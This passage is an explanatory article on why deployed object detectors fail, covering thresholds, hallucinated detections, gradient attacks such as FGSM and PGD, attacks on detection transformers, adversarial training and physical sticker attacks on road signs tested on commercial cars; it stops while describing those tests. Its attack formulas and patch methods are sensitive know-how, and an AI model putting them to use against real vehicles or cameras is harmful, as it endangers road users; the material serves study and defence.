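# Adversarial attacks and hallucinations as causes of failure in deployed vision models

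## How a detector decides, and the ways it can be wrong

An object detector is a model that lists the objects in an image, giving each a box around it, a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Cars use detectors to find other road users, and security companies run them on camera feeds to look for intruders or weapons. Their mistakes have different causes. Someone may have deliberately altered the scene or the image to cause an error; researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The model may report with high confidence an object that does not exist, which part of the field calls a hallucination. Or it may misread an ordinary street because the sun is low or a pedestrian is half hidden behind a van. A passenger in a car that brakes for nothing cannot tell which of these has happened. Finding out, and judging how much each matters, takes some knowledge of how the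 car gets from a camera image to a decision to brake.

### From pixels to candidate boxes

Suppose a car's front camera captures a frame in which a pedestrian steps off the kerb beside a parked van. The detector receives this frame as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on a Stanford course, defines the detector's output as a set of triples (b, c, s), where b = (x, y, w, h) gives the position, width and height of a box, c is one class from a fixed list, and s is a confidence score between 0 and 1. A detector that learned only cars, cyclists and pedestrians has no label for a camel, so it can only ignore the camel or label it as one of those three. A score of 0.9 can't be assumed to mean that the detector is right nine times in ten unless someone has checked.

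The first part of the network, the backbone, turns pixels into features. It slides small filters over the image in layers, each working on the output of the one before. With successive layers, the map gets coarser but the description of each spot gets richer. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones respond to arrangements such as a wheel or a pair of legs. Training adjusts the filters until the predicted boxes closely match those that people drew on the training images, so the filters can learn any pattern that helps, including ones that no person would use to recognise a pedestrian.

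The detector uses the features to compute candidate boxes, far more than there are objects. Faster R-CNN does this in two stages. The first typically lays nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes over every spot of the feature map and gives each an objectness score, which rates how likely the box is to hold an object of any class rather than background. The second stage takes the best candidates, assigns each a class and corrects its box. YOLO ("You Only Look Once", 2016) predicts boxes and classes in one pass. Its original version divided the image into 7 × 7 cells with two boxes each, and scored each box for each class by multiplying the probability that the box held an object, the probability of the class given an object, and an estimate of how well the box fitted.

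Current versions are much denser. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose standard output covers 8,400 positions per image, with four numbers for the box and one score per class at each. It has no separate objectness value, so the class scores also indicate whether an object is present. Nearly all of the 8,400 candidates are background, and the detector has to reject them in every frame, which at 30 frames a second means about 250,000 rejections a second. If one in a million went wrong, the car would still get a false box every four seconds on average. In practice such errors come in bursts, because neighbouring candidates and successive frames show nearly the same thing.

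### The threshold

Two rules turn the candidates into a final list. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on detectors for driving, gives typical settings. The first rule drops every candidate with a score below 0.3. The second, called non-maximum suppression, takes the highest-scoring box that remains, deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than 0.4, and repeats this with the next highest. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second rule is meant to leave one box per object, but two pedestrians walking close together also produce overlapping boxes, and it may delete one of them even though the network correctly found both. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) argues more generally that fixed limits ignore crowding and occlusion, and so often remove valid detections or keep false ones.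 Some newer detectors avoid non-maximum suppression. By default, YOLO26 uses a second output that is trained to give one box per object and returns at most 300 boxes per image, though someone still has to choose the minimum score to act on.

To see the effect of that decision, suppose a set of test images contains 100 pedestrians and an engineer runs the same detector on it at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Pedestrians found | Pedestrians missed | False boxes | Recall | Precision |
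|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96 | 4 | 12 | 96% | 88.9% |
| 0.6 | 88 | 12 | 2 | 88% | 97.8% |

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct (96 of 108 in the first row, 88 of 90 in the second). With the higher threshold, the same network produces ten fewer false boxes but misses eight more pedestrians.

Which row is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Call the harm of a missed pedestrian M and that of a false box F. The higher threshold is better only if 10F is greater than 8M, that is, if a false box does more than four fifths of the harm of a missed pedestrian. That is hard to believe for a car in a city, and most people would choose 0.25. Now suppose that pedestrians on a motorway are a hundred times rarer per frame than in the test images, while false boxes are just as common. The same change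 of threshold then removes ten false boxes and adds 0.08 misses, so it is better if a false box does more than 1/125 of the harm of a miss. A false box that causes hard braking at speed, with a lorry behind, may well do that much harm. A system's exposure is how often it meets the condition that can make it fail, and no test of the detector alone can measure it.

The usual benchmark score, mean average precision, does not reflect the choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, averaged over the classes (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020, *TIDE*). It therefore summarises performance over all thresholds, whereas a detector in a car on the road uses only one. Two detectors with the same score can behave quite differently at the threshold a manufacturer picks.

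### Misses, false detections, wrong labels, wrong positions

A detector makes a miss when it fails to report a real object, and a false detection when it reports an object that is not there, whatever the cause. It gives a wrong label when it puts a box on a real object but names the wrong class, and a wrong position when it names the right class but puts the box in the wrong place.

Counting these errors requires a rule for when a box is close enough, and *TIDE*, a toolkit for diagnosing detectors, provides the common one. A box is correct if it has the right label and overlaps the hand-drawn box by at least 0.5. (A box of the right size, shifted sideways by a third of its width, has an overlap of 0.5, so the rule is fairly lenient.) A box that meets this threshold but has the wrong label is a classification error. A box with the right label but an overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localisation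 error. A box that overlaps no real object by more than 0.1 is a background error, the clearest kind of false detection. *TIDE* has separate categories for boxes wrong in both label and position, for duplicates, and for objects the detector missed.

A single mistake can count as two errors. If the detector labels the pedestrian by the van a cyclist, the evaluation records a false positive for the cyclist and a false negative for the pedestrian. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) accordingly lists wrong labels and wrong positions as forms of false negative, along with complete misses. A count of false negatives doesn't separate these cases, even though they affect braking differently. The car will probably slow down for a pedestrian mislabeled as a cyclist, but it will not slow down for one the detector missed completely.

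Complete misses are also harder to catch while the system is running. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) presents a method that uses the network's internal signals to estimate how likely each reported box is to be wrong. The method cannot cover misses, because an object without a box has no such signals attached to it. Software can recheck a suspicious box, but for a missed pedestrian it could at best search the rejected candidates, which means reconsidering the threshold.

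### From boxes to brakes

A car normally brakes on evidence from more than one frame. A tracker links boxes across frames into objects that persist and move. Under the rule in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019), an unexplained box becomes a tracked object only after detections have matched it in several consecutive frames, and a tracked object that loses its match survives for a set number of frames before the software deletes it. A false box that appears once therefore never reaches the planner, and a tracked pedestrian whom the detector misses for one frame remains tracked. The rule also delays the tracking of real objects. If it requires three frames, at 30 frames a second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres before it starts tracking a pedestrian.

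How much protection tracking gives depends on whether errors in successive frames are independent. If the detector missed 4% of pedestrians in each frame at random, it would miss the same pedestrian three frames in a row about once in 15,600 times. But glare or a sticker on a sign lasts longer than one frame, or a thirtieth of a second, so it can cause the same error repeatedly. Tracking filters out random errors but does little against these persistent causes. Once it has accepted a false object, it will even keep reporting it for a while after the detector stops detecting it.

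The planner takes the tracked objects and chooses a path and a speed, and the controller converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Gammelli and colleagues describe this as a loop of seeing, thinking and acting, in which each action changes what the camera records next. They also note that newer end-to-end systems blur these stages, and that some use a single model to map sensor data directly to actions. Such a system may have no explicit object list to inspect, although the car still has to perceive the pedestrian somehow to stop.

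A wrong output from the vision model (a model-level failure) therefore does not always lead to a wrong action by the vehicle or service that uses it (a system-level failure). *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) places tracking, planning, control and the car's braking distance between the two. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 20 metres to stop. If its detector misses a stop sign from 45 metres away down to 25, about forty frames in a row, and then finds it, the car still stops at the line. If the detector instead finds the sign early but loses it for good just before the braking point, fewer bad frames could carry the car across the line, provided they last longer than the tracker keeps a lost object in memory.

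Security researchers accept in principle the distinction between an error in a model and a failure of the system that uses it. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on automated driving, calls it widely recognised that errors in an AI component need not lead to effects such as collisions. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a system-level attack as successful only if the wrong prediction influences later components and ends in a failure of the system. The distinction also applies outside cars. A security camera's alert may go to a guard, and whether a false detection does harm then depends on what the guard does.

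### The same wrong list from different causes

Suppose the planner receives the entry "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, confidence 0.8" when the road is empty. An attacker may have put up a printed pattern designed to trigger the detector. The camera may have captured an object absent from the training images, such as an inflatable figure outside a car dealer's. Low sun on a wet road may have produced a shape that the detector scored highly. The planner gets the same numbers in each case and brakes in the same way. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) study errors at the point where perception hands over to control, without modelling their source, because different mechanisms can produce the same false, missing or misplaced objects. This is a sensible way to find out how a car reacts, but predicting how often an error will occur or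 preventing it requires knowing the cause.

Researchers use the word "hallucination" in three ways. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses it for confident predictions on out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data, such as an object of a class that the model never learned. Nascimento and colleagues use it for any false perception that reaches the controller, including phantom, missed and displaced vehicles and information that arrives late. In work on vision-language models, which take an image and write text about it, the term first meant objects that a caption mentions but the image does not contain, and later spread to wrong attributes, wrong relations and inaccuracies of any sort, according to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026).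 From here on, unless the text says otherwise, a hallucination, or hallucinated detection, is a confident false detection that no attacker caused, including an unfamiliar object reported as a known class. It is one kind of natural misdetection, the general term for misses, false detections and wrong labels that arise in ordinary use.

Intent also separates safety, which concerns accidental harm, from security, which concerns deliberate harm. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) describes attacks that degrade a model's service or predictions as "deliberate interference" and leaves flaws such as plain inaccuracy out of scope. In practice, intent affects how well the probability of failure can be estimated. The rate of glare depends on weather and road layout, and a manufacturer can estimate it from driven kilometres.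 An attacker chooses the place and the moment and can repeat whatever worked, so a long record without attacks is weak evidence about future ones. Safety and security problems can still overlap, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an adversary can deliberately exploit unfamiliar objects without computing a perturbation or having access to the training data. The same image of the inflatable figure shows a safety problem if the car dealer put the figure there to attract customers and a security problem if somebody put it there to stop traffic.

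Attackers try to cause the same errors that occur naturally. In a hiding attack, the detector misses a real object, and in an appearing attack, it reports an object that is not there. Other attacks change the label. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first two as pushing objectness scores down or up, so their difficulty depends on the threshold. To hide a pedestrian who scores 0.8, an attacker has to lower the score by more than 0.55 if the threshold is 0.25, but only by a little over 0.2 if it is 0.6. Appearing attacks are easier at a low threshold because the score has to rise less, so a designer who lowers the threshold to protect pedestrians also makes it easier for an attacker to create false ones.

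What an attacker can achieve also depends on what they know about the system. In a white-box attack, as NIST's guide defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the architecture and the training data. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which change to the image will move a score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit images and observe the answers, sometimes with scores and sometimes only with labels. Gray-box attacks lie in between. NIST's guide justifies assuming white-box access mainly as a way to test against the worst case, but the assumption is less far-fetched for a commercial car than it sounds, for two reasons. First, attackers can build a substitute model, compute an attack on it, and try that attack on the real target. This often works because different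 models learn similar boundaries between classes. Second, many detectors are publicly available. Jocher and colleagues call the YOLO family the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry, and the code and trained models of YOLO26 are free to download. A company that installs such a model unchanged gives attackers most of what a white-box attack requires.

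## Computed perturbations: small changes that flip an answer

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and six co-authors published *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, which started most of the research on attacks against vision models. They worked with classifiers, which give a single label to a whole image. Starting from a photograph that a classifier labelled correctly, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choosing. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reproduces an example in which the network AlexNet labels a picture of a dog "ostrich" after a change that people cannot see.

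*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the search as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label t, the goal is to find the change r with the smallest length ‖r‖₂ for which the classifier's answer f(x + r) is t. Solving this exactly is too hard, so Szegedy's group used an approximate routine. Random changes near the original image rarely fooled the network, but the directed search reliably found a change that did. The altered images also often fooled other networks, including ones with a different architecture or training data, so they probably did not each exploit a quirk of one network.

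### One step, then many

The original search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation. Every network trains on a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how wrong its output is for image x with true label y and weights θ. Training changes the weights to lower the loss. The attack leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels to raise it:

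x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by exactly ε, the perturbation budget. Here the budget is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel value. A budget of 4/255 allows a change of four brightness levels out of 255. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the budget could raise it more.

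This method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph using ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images. The network's average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%, so a confidence threshold would have stopped few of these errors. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

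A network's loss is not linear, so the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. Take a pixel value of 120 with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2. It can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Four steps in the same direction bring it to the limit, and later steps can still turn it round if the gradient changes sign.

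PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss and miss worse perturbations elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations, though there could still be rare ones that gradients do not lead to.

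### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a simple linear model. Suppose a classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each value that has a negative weight by ε. Every change increases the score, and the total increase is εmn.

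A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 4/255, changes aligned with the weights shift the score by about 23.6. A two-class model that gives its answer a probability of 99.99% has a score of about 9.2, so this shift would make it give the opposite answer with an even higher probability. If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.06 if all weights have the same size. That would move a model from 50% to 51.5%. Both sets of changes alter every pixel by the same amount, but the aligned changes have 388 times the effect, which is the square root of 150,528.

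This explains why random changes failed in 2013. It also predicts that plain linear models should be vulnerable, and they are. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on images altered by the gradient-sign step. In earlier explanations, the cause was the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, which a linear classifier does not have.

Whether deep networks are linear enough for the argument is less clear. Many of them consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along a line from an image to its adversarial version. It found more pieces than along a line in a random direction, and concludes that this falsifies the assumption of local linearity. This does falsify the strict version, but the changes can still add up across many pieces if the slope stays broadly the same from one to the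 next, and the success of a single gradient step suggests that it often does. The larger gap in the linear account is that it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns no person would notice, or why separately trained networks respond to the same ones.

### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns are real. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, which means it tends to indicate the right class. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Suppose a texture feature averages 0.3 and the attacker can shift it by 0.5. The feature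 helps on ordinary images, but under attack its average falls to −0.2, so it tends to indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model learns to use such a feature as readily as it learns to use a dog's ears.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a different label, then treated that label as correct. A picture that any person would still see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the new labels at random, and 43.7% when they had used a rule that always replaced a given class with the same other class. Normal training gave 95.3%,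 and guessing would give 10%.

The lower figure is more convincing because the fixed rule paired the visible object in every training image with the wrong label. A network that had learned from the visible shapes would have done worse than guessing on the test, so its correct answers must have come from what it learned from the invisible changes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that with random labels, the network can still learn a little useful information from the visible shapes.

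Researchers disagree about how generally useful these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, a defence that removed them would discard real information. Some attacks don't use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the samples they produce "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases. They claim only that fragile features are sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and the relabelling experiment supports that well.

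### How near an error ought to be

A third explanation starts from the mistakes networks make on randomly noisy images. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked how close the nearest error should be to the original image, given how often a network makes these mistakes.

Suppose a clean image lies at distance d from a flat boundary, and the network mislabels everything on the far side. Add noise to the image by drawing, for each of its n values, an independent amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is also normal with standard deviation σ, however large n is. The network makes an error when this part exceeds d. The error rate μ is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and solving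 for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

If noise with σ = 0.1 makes the network misclassify 1% of noisy copies, d is 0.233, so some image only 0.233 away from the original also fools it. The noisy copies are typically σ√n away, or 38.8 for an image with 150,528 values, which is 167 times farther. This can happen even if the decision boundary is not unusual.

Ford and colleagues tested the relation on networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For many test images, they found the noise level that gave 1% error and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to what a flat decision boundary would predict.

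The fit is surprising because even slight curvature makes the formula fail. If the boundary curved away from the image with a radius of 1,000, it would recede by r²/2,000 at a sideways distance r. The nearest error would still be at 0.233, and one unit to the side the boundary would have receded by only 0.0005. But the noise moves the image sideways in 150,527 directions at once, a total distance of 38.8, where the boundary would have receded by 0.75. Reaching it would then take almost ten standard deviations, so noise would almost never cause an error. If the boundary curved towards the image instead, nearly every noisy copy would be an error. The same distance to the nearest error is therefore compatible with almost any error rate. Real networks probably fit the formula because their boundaries curve away from the image in some directions and towards it in others, and the effects roughly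 cancel.

The distance to an error predicted by assuming a flat boundary doesn't always match the distance an attack finds. In one ImageNet example, the prediction was 0.246 and PGD found an error at 0.189. In a CIFAR-10 example, the prediction was 0.081 and the search found an error at 0.159, although a search that stops early can also overstate the distance. Networks trained to resist attacks deviated most from the predictions. One such network, trained on handwritten digits, had become robust to small perturbations but was no better at handling noise.

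For images that are already noisy, the assumption of flatness is unnecessary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, for a given error rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error region. As an extreme example, suppose the network errs everywhere outside a sphere centred on the clean image. For a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, the sphere needs a radius of about 38.96. The clean image is that far from the nearest error, but a typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 away, within the limit of 0.233. The noisy case matters for a car because its camera produces noisy images at night.

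The three explanations are compatible because they cover different things. Near-linearity describes how tiny changes accumulate, fragile features explain what the network responds to, and Ford's relation shows how much of the vulnerability to expect given the network's ordinary errors. Ford's relation is the most useful for judging a deployed system, because an engineer can measure errors on noisy images without designing an attack.

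### When the target is a detector

An object detector gives the attacker more to aim at. Nguyen and colleagues divide its training loss into a part for class labels, a part for objectness and a part for box positions. For a candidate box, the objectness part is

−p log p̂ − (1 − p) log(1 − p̂)

where p̂ is the objectness score, and p is 1 if the box holds an object and 0 if it does not. For a hiding attack, the attacker sets p to 0 for every candidate and changes the pixels to lower this loss. Setting p to 1 gives an appearing attack. Raising the box part of the loss shifts or resizes the boxes, and on detectors without an objectness value the attacker can work on the class scores.

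Hiding a pedestrian is harder in one respect than creating a false one, which takes only one successful candidate. Several candidates usually cover a real pedestrian, and the attacker must push all of them below the threshold. If only the best one falls below it, non-maximum suppression keeps the next best.

Attackers with full access to a detector can disrupt both where it places its boxes and how it labels them. *NumbOD*, a 2025 paper by Zhou, Li and colleagues, describes an attack that pulls the corners of predicted boxes towards the corner of the image while raising the score for "background". On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the attack cut the mean average precision of Faster R-CNN from 50.98% to 0.38%, counting predicted boxes that overlapped the true ones by at least 0.5. The most resistant of the nine detectors tested scored 5.49% under attack.

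Many newer detectors are transformers, networks that use attention to relate each part of an image to every other part. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, ICCV 2025) presents an attack on them that adds to PGD a map A, which weights the change to each pixel. The attacker starts with random noise P inside the budget and sets every weight in A to 1. The altered image is x plus the product of A and P, projected back into the budget. After each pass through the detector, gradients of the class and box losses update both P and A, so the changes grow where they do most damage, including unexpected places such as the sky above a boat. The budget was 0.031, or 8/255, and the attack took ten steps.

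Yahn and colleagues ran the general attack, a hiding version and an appearing version on 5,000 COCO images and twelve detectors. Five of the twelve show the range:

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Clean mAP | General attack | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 40 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| AlignDETR | 48 | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Swin-L | 217 | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
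| DETA | 219 | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| EVA | 1,037 | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |

The appearing attack on AlignDETR caused the largest fall, 37.8-fold. Model size gave little protection. EVA has 26 times as many parameters as DETR-R50, but the hiding attack reduced both models' scores to below 5. Learning the map A made the attack about 15% more effective on average than the same attack without it.

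The comparison with earlier attacks is less informative. The paper reports an 82.7% improvement over the next strongest attack on Swin, but that attack computed its changes on a different model, without access to Swin. Mean average precision is also a poor guide to whether the detector finds a particular object. The attack most often failed because the detector still found the main subject of the picture, such as a person, and a car can still brake for a pedestrian it detects.

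Another obstacle is the time the attack takes, which was 1.45 seconds per image for DETR-R50 and 54 seconds for EVA on a data-centre processor. A camera running at 30 frames a second would have recorded 43 more frames before the faster attack was ready. The attacker would also need to alter the digital image between the camera and the detector, which is why attacks on real cars mostly use printed patches or other objects in the scene.

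### Trying one model's attack on another

Attacks computed on a substitute model often transfer to the real target. According to the features account, this happens because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five architectures on the mislabelled images, which had all been altered using a single original network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

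Perturbations transfer less well between detectors than the early work on classifiers might suggest. Nguyen and colleagues computed changes on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with a budget of 10/255, and tested them on detectors the attack had not used. The mean average precision of a Faster R-CNN with a larger backbone fell by 15.1% of its original value, against 5.3% for random noise of the same size. The score of the largest version of Grounding DINO, a newer detector also trained on text, fell by 4.1%, against 2.5% for noise. Computing the changes on four detectors instead of two increased the drops to 23.3% and 6.1%. At the same budget, an attack with full access to YOLOv3 cut its score by 60.2%.

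On Grounding DINO, the most recent detector in the study, a transferred attack did only a little more harm than noise on average. But changes computed on two detectors lowered its score by 11.9% for objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, compared with 1.5% for large ones. Distant pedestrians appear small in an image, and a car at motorway speed has to detect them while they are still far away.

Resistance to one kind of attacker is also a poor predictor of resistance to the other. Of seven detectors, a small version of YOLOv3 lost the most when the attacker had full access (43.4%) and the least to transferred attacks (4.4% on average). A company that tested all seven only against transferred attacks would have ranked it safest.

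### Training against the attack

The obvious defence is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with gradient-sign examples and cut the error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more. But Mądry and colleagues found that with larger perturbation budgets, networks trained on gradient-sign examples resisted only that single-step attack and failed against PGD.

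Their own method, adversarial training with PGD, solves a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For every batch of images, adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to look for the change δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered images. With seven PGD steps, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, this takes roughly eight times as much computation as normal training. Adversarial training also needs a large network, which is a problem for a detector that has to run on a car's own computer. Small networks trained against strong attacks gave every image the same label.

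On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the defended network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the changes were computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they were computed on an undefended copy. On clean images it scored 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with normal training. The features account predicts this lower accuracy on clean images, because adversarial training stops the network from using features that are fragile but informative.

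Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the undefended network gets every attacked image wrong and all errors do equal harm. The defence then raises accuracy by 45.8 points on attacked images and lowers it by 7.9 on the rest, so it is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than about one image in seven. No car on the road faces attacks nearly that often. The calculation understates the defence's value in one way, because an attacker can choose the moment when an error does most harm.

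Later work has improved the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. The usual benchmark for CIFAR-10 is RobustBench, which tests models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on it at the 8/255 perturbation limit. In an older copy of the table, in *Initial Query* on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, the top two models have robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69%. Both used 50 million extra synthetic training images and scored about 93% on clean images. By June 2026 the model with 70.69% had dropped to fifth and a larger network was first, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), so the record is above 71%. If a defence lowers accuracy on clean images by two points and raises it on attacked images by 70, it improves overall accuracy once attackers alter more than about one image in 36. Some loss of clean accuracy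 is still usual. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a modest loss for its own method and calls it a common trade-off.

These scores are for tiny images in ten classes and for one kind of change, in which no pixel changes by more than 8/255. A sticker on a road sign alters a few pixels by far more than that, so the scores don't apply to it.

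Adversarial training can also make natural errors more frequent. Ford and colleagues found that it helped CIFAR-10 networks with noise and blur but hurt them in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 85.7% for the ordinary network and 55.3% for the defended one. A manufacturer that hardened its detector against computed perturbations without testing it in fog could easily make its car more dangerous.

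## Physical attacks: patched signs on commercial cars and staged obstacles

Researchers have put stickers on signs, laid posters on roads and shone lights at lenses to change what a car's camera records. These attacks don't require access to the car, but they give the attacker much less control over the pixels. A perturbation budget of 4/255 is probably smaller than the colour error of an ordinary printer. Physical attacks therefore usually limit the area that changes instead of how far each pixel may change, so a patch can have any colours as long as it fits on the sign.

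### One pattern for every view

The pattern has to keep working as the car approaches. To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide appears about 17 pixels wide at 45 metres and 150 at 5 metres. A 10 cm sticker on it grows from about two pixels to 20. Meanwhile, the viewing angle changes, the sun may go behind a cloud, and vibration blurs some frames. A pattern computed for a single photograph depends on exact pixel values and would probably fail in most of these views.

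*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the standard remedy, Expectation Over Transformation. The attacker looks for the one pattern δ that maximises

average over x and t of log p(y* | R(x, δ, t))

Here x is a background scene and t is a set of viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and brightness. R draws the pattern into the scene under those conditions, and p is the probability that the model gives the wrong answer y*. The search can follow gradients, as PGD does, but it averages over many simulated views instead of using one image. The best-known object made this way is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

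A patch optimised over many sign sizes has to compromise between them, and can do worse overall than one optimised over fewer sizes. In 2023, Wang, Luo and colleagues computed two stop-sign patches to fool the detector YOLOv2 and tested them in simulation. They optimised one over a narrow range of sign sizes and the other over nearly every size at which YOLOv2 could detect the sign. The wide-range patch hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 metres and in at least 99% beyond 25 metres, but in no more than 6.1% between 5 and 20 metres. Averaged over all distances, the narrow-range patch had a higher success rate, at 70.5% against 51.9%.

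Researchers disagreed at first about whether physical attacks would work outdoors. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) traces the dispute from a first demonstration in 2016, through a 2017 objection that realistic changes of view defeat such attacks, to the stop-sign stickers of Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and their co-authors. Their paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), was presented at a conference in 2018 and made the subject famous. When they put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, a classifier gave the researchers' chosen wrong label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

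The model in that test only had to name a sign. A hiding attack on a detector has to suppress every candidate box over the sign, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply, reported that the stickers failed to do this. In 2018 the group that made the stickers published a version for detectors, with a success rate of about 63.5% from within 30 feet (9 metres). Others later developed attacks that worked from farther away, but by 2024 researchers had tried such attacks on very few real cars.

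### Thirty tests on four cars

For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four ordinary cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and drove them past altered signs. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

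The researchers chose the three published hiding attacks that had worked outdoors on models other than the ones used to compute them: RP2 (the sticker group's method for detectors), SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three. They computed each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign, which gave six altered versions of each sign.

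The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in bright afternoon sun, with three runs per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. The timing differs because these cars show a new speed limit only once it applies.

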